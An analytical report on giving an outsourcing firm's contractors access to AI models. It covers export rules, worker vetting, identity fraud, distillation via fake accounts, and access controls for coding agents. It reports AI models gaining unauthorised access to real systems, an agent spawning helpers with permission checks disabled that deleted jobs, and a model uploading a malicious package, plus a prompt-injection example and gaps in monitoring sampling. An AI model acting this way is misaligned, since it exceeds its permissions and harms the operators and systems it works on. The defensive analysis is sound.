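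The two sets of laws are more compatible than these cases suggest. The ITAR's definition of a foreign person, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.63 Foreign person* (2024), takes its category of "protected individual" from the anti-discrimination statute, so an employer that applies the export rules correctly has no reason to turn away a refugee or permanent resident. Both companies got into trouble by adding restrictions that the export rules didn't contain.

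The Justice Department advises employers to keep the export assessment separate from the check on permission to work. For Norvane's American office, this means asking about citizenship or immigration status only as far as a particular job requires, and keeping the answer out of the ordinary hiring file. Advertising for "US citizens only" would usually be a mistake, even for a project under the ITAR.

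The act is less clear about refusing a model account to someone who already has a job. It covers hiring, firing and recruitment, and refusing an account is none of these. But if nobody can do the job without the model, refusing the account may amount to refusing the job. Norvane would be wise to treat refusing an account the same way as refusing a job.

Since restarting its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025, the Justice Department has concentrated on employers that favour foreign workers with temporary visas. Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, an IT services company in Virginia, settled after an AI tool wrote job advertisements limited to certain visa holders, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements*.

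OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over similar allegations (Law360, *OpenAI To Pay $3.2M In DOJ Visa Worker Bias Settlement*). In October 2026 a data company agreed to pay $2 million and accept a two-year suspension from a federal programme for hiring foreign workers (Hoff, 2026, *Data Co. To Pay $2M To Resolve Feds' US Worker Bias Probe*). None of these was an export-control case, but they matter to outsourcers because many staff American projects with both local employees and visa holders. An outsourcer can't safely hire only citizens to solve an export problem or only visa holders to solve a staffing problem.

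These limits apply to employment in the United States. Norvane's offices in Pune, Manila, Kraków and Toronto must also follow local employment law, which may restrict what they can ask or how they use the answers.

### Risk-based vetting

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose assessing individuals in sensitive roles instead of excluding all foreign staff. They want the government to publish a clear framework so that AI companies know in advance which checks it will accept. Their proposal concerns employees of American AI laboratories, who may work with model weights, source code and unreleased models. An unreleased model's answers can contain controlled information, so the risk they describe exists even if model access isn't itself treated as an export.

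Khawam and Schnabel also want to prevent another sudden exclusion. According to their article, carried by Homeland Security Newswire, The Information had reported that before the June executive order, officials considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the order. The letter to Anthropic ten days later temporarily had the effect of such a ban on the company's foreign staff.

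The government had offered a more cooperative approach a week before the letter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with vetting personnel.

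The memorandum only offers help. It doesn't set a standard for approving a worker, explain how to appeal, or promise that vetted staff will keep access if BIS sends another letter. It also doesn't mention contractors. A US provider could ask for help with the people who test its unreleased models, but an Indian outsourcer has much less reason to expect it.

Private companies already do a version of this vetting when they screen workers under section 734.20(c). The employer must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and show them to BIS on request. Section 126.18 of the ITAR lets some foreign companies use similar screening or rely on security clearances from their own governments.

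These rules support Khawam and Schnabel's case because they show that export law can allow foreign employees to have access while still addressing the risk. They also show that vetting can bring nationality back indirectly. A Chinese citizen in Toronto is much more likely than a Canadian colleague to have Chinese relatives, friends and former employers. If the screener rejects everyone with such contacts, the result will be close to a nationality ban.

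### Vetting 50,000 contractors

The effort of vetting workers depends heavily on how much each check covers. If a simple review took two hours per person, vetting all of Norvane's 50,000 workers would take 100,000 hours, or about 56 reviewers working for a year. A ten-hour investigation of each worker would take about 278 reviewers the same time. These times are assumptions, but even two hours per person is a lot of effort to spend on people who mainly use a model to draft emails and fix payroll software.

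A US agency may also know very little about a 24-year-old developer in Pune, so a clean result from its check could mean only that it has no records. An Indian or Polish agency might know more, but Norvane can't assume that the agency will investigate thousands of private-sector workers for an American AI company. Staff also leave, change projects and form new connections, so a check done at hiring soon goes out of date.

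Vetting only the workers with sensitive access is much more realistic. At ten hours each, vetting the 200 people on the Aldermark project would take 2,000 hours, a little over a year's work for one reviewer. Norvane could reduce that by vetting only those who need the turbine-blade files. Everyone else would still go through the checks on location, employer and sanctions lists.

The cut-off should depend on what a worker can access, not on who employs them. A contract rater testing an unreleased model from Manila may see more dangerous answers than a permanent engineer in Ohio who uses the public version. These raters are the contractors most like the laboratory staff Khawam and Schnabel have in mind, but they often work on short contracts for several customers and are hired through a recruiter. To vet them properly, a provider may have to hire fewer of them for longer, at a higher cost.

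## Checking who and where a worker is

Every check of a worker's nationality, employer or location assumes the company knows who is using the account. Norvane could spend ten hours vetting each of the 200 people on the Aldermark project and still show the furnace settings to a stranger if one of them had taken the job under another person's name or lent a login to a cousin.

### Four separate facts

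Identity proofing establishes that an account holder is a particular real person. Authentication shows that the person logging in is the same account holder as last time, but not who they are. Eligibility means the person is allowed to use this model or see this file. Presence means the person is at the keyboard and is where the company thinks they are.

A valid login doesn't prove who or where a worker is. An impostor with the right password can log in every day, and a developer who is supposed to work in Kraków can use their own login while secretly working from a relative's flat abroad.

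The standard US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote it for federal systems but lets private companies adopt it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines identity proofing as linking someone who uses an online service to a real-life person "to some degree of assurance". It does not cover decisions about who is entitled to a service. Its core facts are a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identifier such as a passport number. The list omits citizenship, so Norvane could follow the guidelines exactly and still not know whether a worker may see the blade settings.

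| Fact | Who can best establish it | What the other companies usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | The company that hires the worker, which may be a staffing agency | The hiring company's word |
| Authentication | Whoever runs the login, ideally Norvane | A message that the login succeeded |
| Eligibility | No single company. Norvane knows the worker, Aldermark knows the files and the provider knows its own restrictions. | One part of the answer each |
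| Presence | Norvane, if the worker is in its office. Nobody can be sure about a worker at home. | An internet address, which may mislead |

Coding agents make it harder to check whether a worker is present, because an agent can keep working for hours after the worker stops. The important facts are then who gave the agent its instructions and who reads the result.

### Workers with false identities

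The best-documented failures involve North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and pass most of their earnings to their government. Accomplices in the United States often run "laptop farms", homes where they keep company laptops switched on so that a worker overseas appears to be there.

In April 2026, a federal court sentenced two New Jersey men to nine and almost eight years in prison. Their group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme earned more than $5 million for North Korea and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One person overseas also accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops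 AI-powered equipment and stole data marked as controlled under the ITAR.

Five men pleaded guilty in November 2025 over schemes that helped North Korean IT workers and affected more than 136 companies, according to The Hacker News' *Five Plead Guilty in U.S. for Helping North Korean IT Workers* (2025). In October 2026, prosecutors announced charges over jobs at more than 70 companies, which they allege earned North Korea about $3 million. The month before, FBI agents had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

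These figures count companies that prosecutors know about. They don't show what share of remote workers are impostors, so Norvane can't use them to estimate how many to expect among its 50,000.

The case of Matthew Knoot shows how an impostor can pass several checks at once. Companies shipped laptops to Knoot's home in Nashville for an employee they knew as "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity had been stolen. A North Korean worker then used the laptops from China, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The companies still saw their own laptops, correct logins and a Nashville address.

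Meeting the worker in person helps less than one might expect. An investigator told Fortune (2026) that some Americans take drug tests for North Korean workers, or sit in the office while someone else does the work. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning governments issued in July, describes the same problem outside the United States, where people in third countries lend the workers their identity documents, do interviews for them and even meet employers.

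Outsourcing makes this easier. The FBI warned in July 2025 that companies using outside IT vendors are more vulnerable because they don't do the hiring themselves, and that contract work is a common way in. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), the investigator Michael Barnhart says that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for such workers, and that some workers join subcontractors "to reach larger targets". Another defendant, Erick Prince, used his own company to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false names.

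Aldermark therefore shouldn't treat a supplier's certificate as proof of identity. It should ask how Norvane checks its workers, and Norvane should itself check the agency workers in Manila.

### A design for Norvane

If Norvane hires an engineer in Kraków, it first asks for an identity document, confirms that the document is genuine, checks the details against a reliable source and compares the photo with the engineer's live face. Temoshok and colleagues set three levels for such checks. Level 1 gives some assurance that the applicant matches a real identity. Level 2 requires more evidence and a stronger check that it belongs to the applicant, and Norvane can do this check remotely. Level 3 requires a meeting with a trained staff member at a controlled site, and a biometric record such as a facial image or fingerprint.

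Level 2 is reasonable for an ordinary seat, and level 3 for the Aldermark project. Neither level allows a company to verify someone by asking about details from their past, such as an old address, since a thief may know the answers. The current guidelines also add controls against deepfakes (NIST, 2025).

Norvane should keep an image from the check so that the engineer's manager can confirm that the same person turns up for work. The FBI recommends this because one person sometimes passes the interview and another does the job. It also advises employers to give no access until the background check is complete, to send laptops to the address on the worker's identity documents, and to ask for more evidence if the worker wants another address. Staff who do the checks could be bribed, so a second person should review sensitive cases.

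The engineer then gets one Norvane login for email, code and the model (single sign-on). The provider relies on Norvane to confirm the engineer's identity and doesn't issue a separate password. Norvane can therefore apply the same rules everywhere and revoke all of the engineer's access at once, but any error in its staff records carries over to the provider.

A password is easy to share, so the login should also require a physical security key, which holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already requires one from individuals who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. OpenAI says a login secret saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. An engineer could still hand the key to somebody else but would then be unable to log in, which makes casual sharing inconvenient.

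Lost keys are a weak point because an impostor can claim to have lost one. OpenAI makes users of its strictest account protection wait 48 hours after they start account recovery with a valid recovery key. Norvane could compare the engineer's face with the hiring record before it issues a replacement key.

Workers should be able to use the model only from a laptop that Norvane manages. Norvane can then block remote-control software it hasn't approved and detect changes to the laptop's settings. An accomplice who has the laptop at home may still get around these controls, so workers should do the most sensitive work in an office.

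Location signals can catch the developer in the relative's flat. An internet address in an unexpected country is a reason to ask a question but isn't proof, because a company network or a roaming phone can route traffic through another country. Some warning signs also depend on the workplace. The July alert advises online job platforms to look for many accounts that share one internet address, but that is normal in Norvane's Pune office. One account in use from several distant addresses within an hour would be suspicious both on a job platform and in the office.

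Norvane also has to repeat the checks. Once a year is probably enough for someone who uses the model to write emails. For the Aldermark team, Norvane could add short, unannounced video calls and compare each worker's face with the images from hiring. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists reluctance to appear on follow-up video calls as a warning sign. A bad connection can look like reluctance, so Norvane should try a missed call again before suspending the account.

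Norvane should end the engineer's access on the day they leave. Disabling the single login prevents new sessions, but it may not revoke an API key or stop a running coding agent, so Norvane has to cancel those separately. Norvane also needs the Manila agency to promise to report departures the same day, because agency workers may never appear in Norvane's payroll.

### A signed statement of eligibility

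Norvane also needs a way to tell the provider what the engineer may do. A short statement would be better than a copy of the passport. It could say, for example, that this account may use the turbine-blade workspace, only from Canada, until 31 January. Norvane would sign the statement digitally so the provider could confirm that Norvane wrote it and that nobody had altered it. The provider would compare the permitted country with the current location signals and refuse access if they differed.

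The building blocks for a signed eligibility statement already exist. A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers federation, in which one organisation passes login results and facts about a user to services that others run. NIST also provides for signed bundles of facts and for derived values, such as "over 18" in place of a birth date. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions such statements in its public verification instructions, so Norvane would have to negotiate one.

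The statement has to be specific about what the worker may access. The Polish engineer in Kraków is allowed to work on Aldermark's payroll software but needs a licence to see the blade settings, so a simple "eligible" would be wrong for the blade settings. The statement also needs to expire soon after it is issued, because a worker's permit or a client's project can end before the next annual check.

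A signature proves only that Norvane made the statement. If an impostor fooled Norvane at hiring, Norvane would sign a false statement in good faith. The provider might still face a civil penalty for an illegal export, so it may want to audit Norvane's checks or, for the most sensitive work, verify workers' citizenship itself.

Such statements would have given Anthropic a quicker way to sort its business customers in June, when it couldn't check nationality in real time. They would not have helped with the many individuals who subscribed without an employer.

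### The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic asks some users for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A company called Persona collects the images. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that the checks began in April 2026 with some consumer accounts, and that a July change to the privacy policy covered the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. A firm like Norvane would buy 50,000 seats under a different plan.

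OpenAI may require a business check, an identity check or both before it grants access to certain features or models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that one person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, but it could also cause problems for a Norvane administrator who has already verified a personal account.

A provider can verify an organisation without checking its staff. When OpenAI introduced its check in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified the organisation, not each user. OpenAI's newer Daybreak programme checks individuals more strictly, but organisations join through a separate process, and the account protection that individuals must switch on isn't available for company-managed accounts. Norvane therefore can't assume the provider has checked any of its engineers.

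Both companies accept a driving licence, which often doesn't show citizenship. So if the government repeated its June order, a provider that had checked every user's ID under these rules might still not know which users were foreign persons.

### Distillation through false accounts

Anthropic's largest reported account failures involved customers in China, where it doesn't sell Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

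In a later, larger case, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a June letter that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy engineer could easily send that many, so a limit on each account might not have caught the campaign. The accounts stood out as a group. In the February cases, Anthropic looked for large numbers of similar prompts on a narrow set of skills, and in DeepSeek's case it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

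Anthropic wrote that the companies often reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the routes such customers exploited most.

Identity checks would make this more expensive, especially if each person could verify only one account, but they wouldn't stop it, because people also sell and rent identities. One man who pleaded guilty in the North Korean cases managed as many as 871 identities, according to The Hacker News. An operation of 24,000 accounts with one identity each would need about 28 times as many.

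A contractor firm's accounts could attract the same buyers. If a Norvane worker in Manila rents out a login, the account still belongs to a real employee who passed every check at hiring. The security key and managed laptop make the login harder to rent out, and comparing activity across accounts may reveal a group of workers who are all renting out their logins.

### False alarms among 50,000 workers

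Suppose that 100 of Norvane's 50,000 workers are ineligible, and that a check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The check sounds accurate.

The check flags 95 of the 100 ineligible workers, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,900, which is 499 people. Of the 594 workers on Norvane's list, only about 16% are ineligible.

Catching all 100 would raise that share only to about 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 66%. Norvane should therefore put more effort into avoiding false alarms than into automatically catching the last few ineligible workers. Repeating the check every month would wrongly flag about 5,700 eligible workers at least once in a year, if the errors were independent.

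Somebody therefore has to review each flag before Norvane punishes anyone. At half an hour each, 594 reviews take 297 hours, or about four working days for ten people. Norvane would need 198 trained reviewers working at once to review every flag in the roughly 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June.

With a deadline like that, Norvane can only suspend all 594 workers, even though most of them were wrongly flagged. This is still much better than cutting off 50,000 people, and Norvane could soften the suspension by removing access to the restricted model or workspace while leaving an ordinary model available. But the 5 workers the check missed would still have access. If an order allows no errors, a cautious provider will switch the model off for everyone, however good its checks are. A government that wants a narrower response has to allow time for review or accept some mistakes.

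Flagged workers need a real way to appeal. Temoshok and colleagues require identity services to have a procedure for people who fail a fraud check, and suggest that a trained "trusted referee" review the case using a summary of what went wrong. Anthropic lets users try again and contact its staff. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result and it won't give details of a decision. Some users may get another attempt, and those who fail keep their existing access.

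Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation can help an impostor do better next time. But providers also make mistakes. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak access because of a technical fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. An engineer who needs the model for work could lose a project that way. Norvane should keep paying a suspended worker and have a person decide the appeal within a day or two.

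### Cost, missing documents and identity data

Checking everyone thoroughly is expensive and takes a lot of time. If a security key costs $30 and each worker needs a spare, keys for 50,000 workers would cost $3 million. In-person checks, at 20 minutes each, would take almost 17,000 hours. For the 200 people on the Aldermark project, the keys would cost $12,000 and the checks would take about 67 hours. Giving everyone keys is easier to justify than checking everyone in person, because $60 is about two months of the allowance that Accenture gives most of its Claude users, and stolen passwords can expose email and payroll as well as the model.

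Strict document rules also exclude honest people, such as workers with an expired passport, a recent name change or a document from a country the provider doesn't support. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired and digital IDs. Temoshok and colleagues, by contrast, treat some digital documents as good evidence, let a service decide whether to accept expired documents, and allow someone who knows the applicant to vouch for them.

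Norvane is better placed than a provider to make these exceptions, because it can meet the worker in its Manila office, call a former employer and ask a trained referee to decide. An impostor would seek these exceptions too, so the referee should need a second person's approval before granting access to controlled files.

The objection about privacy is harder to answer. An identity check may collect a passport, a home address and a facial template, and a worker can't change their face after a leak the way they could change a password. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or train models on them. That limits Anthropic's use of the data, but a worker in Manila might still have to give the same passport to the agency, Norvane and a provider's vendor, and all three would have to store it safely.

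Those copies can also enable the fraud the checks are meant to prevent. Lyngaas reported that in the New Jersey case, members of the group used background-check firms to find Americans whose identities they could steal. Norvane can reduce the risk by checking the document once and sending the provider only the signed statement.

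## Limiting and supervising what a contractor account can reach

In April 2026, a small group of people used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, without permission. They reached it through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. At least one of them was actually employed as a contractor, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

### The April 2026 incident

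Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to a limited number of companies because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

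One member of the group had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models on behalf of another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, which summarised Bloomberg's report. The group also used information about Anthropic leaked from Mercor, which supplies raters and testers to several AI providers. Neither Anthropic nor TechRadar named the vendor whose systems the group used to gain access.

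The Mercor breach extended well beyond its part in this incident. Hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including job applicants' profiles and personal information, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They got in through a compromised open-source tool that Mercor used. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, which also faced several class-action suits.

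At first, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond that environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

Anthropic gave more detail in an August report on the risks of its models. After an outside tip, it found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

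This is almost certainly the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the two weeks all match. The accounts differ on who took part. Bloomberg described an online forum with one contractor in it, while Anthropic described several contractors.

The known harm is small. Anthropic says nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The group reportedly asked Mythos for simple things such as websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. This account comes from people with a reason to sound harmless, but thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also reviewed the logs. The blogger's main worry was distillation, which can look like ordinary use.

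The contractor in Bloomberg's account was authorised to evaluate Anthropic's models but had not been assigned Mythos Preview. Companies often record only that a person is approved, but they also need to record which models the person is approved for. The system that runs the model has to check that record at every request.

### Controls that would have changed the outcome

The group used ordinary, well-known techniques, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Ordinary controls would have done much to stop them.

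Least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task requires, fits the incident best. If Anthropic's servers had limited the key to the models its holders were supposed to rate, a request for Mythos Preview would have failed no matter who sent it. The same rule can apply to projects. A Norvane engineer who maintains Aldermark's payroll software could use the public model and the payroll repository but would need separate approval for the turbine-blade workspace.

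Keeping those permissions current is a lot of work. If each of Norvane's 50,000 workers changed projects twice a year, their permissions would require 100,000 updates a year, or about 400 every working day. Norvane would need to generate the permissions from its staffing records, so a mistake in those records would give workers the wrong access.

A provider can also keep unreleased models at a separate endpoint with its own accounts. The provider should assume that the endpoint's address will leak, because contractors talk and suppliers get hacked, but a key for rating released models wouldn't work there. A separate endpoint would probably have kept these contractors out of Mythos Preview, but it can't stop an approved tester from showing the model to friends.

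Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works, so a thief who copies a one-hour key once can use it for an hour at most. Short expiry times would have helped much less in April if the contractors could have got a new key each time the old one expired. Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report.

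Isolation seems to have partly worked. The contractors had access through a vendor environment separate from Anthropic's main systems, which helps explain why customer data stayed out of reach. But that environment included the model, which was the most sensitive thing available to them.

An isolated environment also has to stop the model from reaching outside systems. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured third-party test environment had let the models reach the internet. A vendor therefore needs to test its outgoing connections as well as its logins.

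Rate limits matter for distillation but wouldn't have affected anyone building a few websites. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts the minimum for a successful distillation attack, ai.rud.is reports. The group would have needed about 714 a day to collect that many in two weeks. A cap of 500 a day on the key would have limited the group to 7,000, although a group with several keys could have got around the cap.

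Logging by named person links every request to the worker who made it. If ten raters share one API key, the provider can see that someone used Mythos but not who. To fix this, the vendor's system can give each worker a separate credential and send the provider a number that the vendor can match to a name. Prompt logs also contain sensitive data, so companies have to decide how long to keep them.

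Anthropic found a much bigger logging failure on the same rating platforms. The Next Web reported that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

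Anthropic later had a model search the saved transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it came far too late to block anything.

Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour, would probably not have flagged the forum group's websites if it examined only the content of prompts. An alarm that goes off whenever a rating account calls a model not assigned to it would have been simpler and worked better, because the first request would have triggered it.

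Many monitoring systems check only a sample of the traffic, so they are less likely to catch occasional misuse. Anthropic checks 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. At that rate, a person who sends 100 bad requests has about an 18% chance of having even one checked. Checks on who is calling which model take little enough compute to run on every request.

Revocation was the strongest part of Anthropic's response. It took 90 minutes, less than half of one percent of the two weeks for which Mythos Preview was exposed, so Anthropic could have shortened the exposure far more by learning about the problem sooner than by revoking the key faster.

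Audit rights let a provider inspect the companies that supply its workers. Vendors had vetted the 50,000 people on the rating platforms, and Anthropic concluded that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kinds of would-be weapon makers. An audit could have revealed this in 2025. The right also has to cover the vendors' own suppliers, because Anthropic's contract with Norvane would not by itself let Anthropic inspect the staffing agency in Manila. Norvane would have to put the same clause in its contract with the agency, and someone would have to carry out the inspections.

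### Access by capability

Providers increasingly offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5. Mythos 5 customers get fewer refusals, and Anthropic relies more on knowing who they are.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, let individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals on defensive security work, and let companies request access for a whole team. OpenAI's newer Daybreak programme also handles individuals and organisations separately.

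Approving an organisation can give many people access. Anthropic first offered Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of their employees probably had access, and he thought a leak was bound to happen (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A provider can reduce that risk by approving a named group within each company and limiting the group's size.

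NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market listing filing that customer verification varies by access channel. A provider that carefully checks its direct customers before admitting them to a restricted tier must hold cloud resellers to the same standard, because customers it would reject could otherwise get in through a reseller.

A blogger at ai.rud.is considers the freely available model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos, and so questions how much is achieved by limiting Mythos to invited users. If the blogger is right, restricting Mythos does little to keep dangerous abilities from a determined attacker. Controlling contractors' accounts would still be worthwhile, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone access to Aldermark's repositories.

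Delegation causes the most trouble for contractors. Suppose Anthropic invites Aldermark to use Mythos 5. An Aldermark administrator can probably create an account for a Norvane engineer in five minutes, since outsourced staff often have client email addresses, but that doesn't mean Aldermark has permission to share the model. Likewise, an invitation to Norvane doesn't give Norvane permission to run Mythos 5 on Aldermark's code.

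Contractors of an approved organisation should assume they don't qualify until the provider agrees in writing. It is unclear whether "team" includes people who work for an outsourcer. The word "employees" in the Commerce Department's June list of trusted partners was also unclear. Approval of one Deloitte member firm wouldn't obviously cover the others either.

A sensible agreement would name the contractor firm and the project, cap the number of users, and set an end date. It would let Aldermark propose users but leave the decision to the provider, and it would forbid Norvane from passing access to its subcontractors. Of the 200 people on the Aldermark project, perhaps 12 security specialists would need Mythos 5.

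Refusing all contractors can also leave the provider knowing less about who uses the model's answers. If Norvane's engineers fix Aldermark's security flaws but can't use the model that finds them, someone at Aldermark will probably run the prompts for them and email the answers. The provider would then see only the Aldermark employee, not the 12 engineers it could have approved openly.

### Coding agents on a client's systems

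A coding agent usually has all of the worker's permissions, so a Norvane engineer who can open 40 of Aldermark's repositories gives the agent access to all 40, even when the task concerns only one.

The agent should get a scoped token instead, a temporary credential that permits particular actions on particular systems. Its access should cover only what the worker may reach, what the task requires and what the client permits agents to touch. In set notation, with *W*, *T* and *C* for those three sets, the agent's access is:

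*A* = *W* ∩ *T* ∩ *C*

Suppose the engineer in Pune can open 40 repositories and fixing the pressure reading requires two of them, but Aldermark has closed one of those two to agents because it contains the blade settings. The agent can then open only one repository. If a file there contains a hidden instruction to collect passwords from the other 39, the agent can't carry it out.

Some actions are too risky to leave to the agent even within its scope. Norvane and Aldermark might agree on permissions like these:

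| Action | Agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Read files in the assigned repository | Allowed |
| Run tests on a copy that holds no real data | Allowed |
| Change code | May propose a change, which another engineer must review |
| Install new software or contact a new outside address | The engineer must approve each request |
| Read passwords, change permissions or delete live data | Blocked. A person must do it through the usual process. |

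Approval requests stop working as a safeguard when they come too often. If agents interrupted each of the 200 Aldermark workers 40 times a day, the team would face 8,000 requests daily, and many people would start clicking "yes" without reading. It's better to block the worst actions and ask for approval only when an engineer might refuse.

An accident at Anthropic shows what can happen when an agent runs outside these limits. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, ai.rud.is reports. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many other jobs, which alerted people to the problem.

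Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't be sure because it has no record of what the agent did. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. For a contractor firm, the lesson is that an agent must never be able to give a helper more access than the agent itself has.

Instructions to behave carefully cannot replace limits on an agent's access. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while stating that it believed it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's assessment, the model still took offensive actions when Anthropic changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The test had deliberately removed the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary coding agent is less likely to act this way. A network block would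 have prevented the upload with or without those safeguards.

Attribution means being able to tell who or what took an action. If an agent deletes a file while using an engineer's login, Aldermark's records show that the engineer deleted it. The agent should have its own identity, and each entry should record the agent, the engineer who gave it the task and the person who approved the step. Without these details, an engineer may be blamed for an agent's mistake or can falsely blame the agent for their own actions.

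Most vendor agreements were not written for a model that can exceed its instructions or act without a human checkpoint, according to the National Law Review's *For Those About to Agentic, We Salute You!*. Norvane and Aldermark should agree in advance who pays if an agent deletes a production database using a permission that Norvane requested and Aldermark granted.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

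Some clients try to control access by having a trusted person supervise an untrusted one. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. Because the department restricted who could handle its sensitive data, Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", sat between the engineers and the systems.

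An engineer in China would describe the problem and send the commands to fix it, and the escort would enter them. The data was unclassified, but some of it supported military operations. Many escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers did, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. One job advertisement offered $18 an hour. Escorts told ProPublica that they couldn't really tell whether a command was malicious.

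Microsoft replied that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and had an internal process for reviewing requests. ProPublica did not report any theft or sabotage through the arrangement. But such escorts would have missed a well-hidden attack, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the programme, and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the code. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had mentioned escorts in the security plan it gave the department, but not that the engineers they escorted were in China. That December, Congress barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from access to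 the department's cloud systems.

An escort provides some protection because the engineer has no direct login, can't copy a whole database unnoticed, and leaves a record of each request. The escort may also catch a crude mistake, such as a command to delete everything.

An escort provides much weaker protection against a skilled and dishonest engineer, because the engineer chooses the commands. Even an escort who understands most commands offers little safety if the engineer can put the attack in one the escort doesn't understand. The escort is also there to get the repair done, and refusing a command means delaying an urgent fix and challenging an expert without being able to explain what is wrong.

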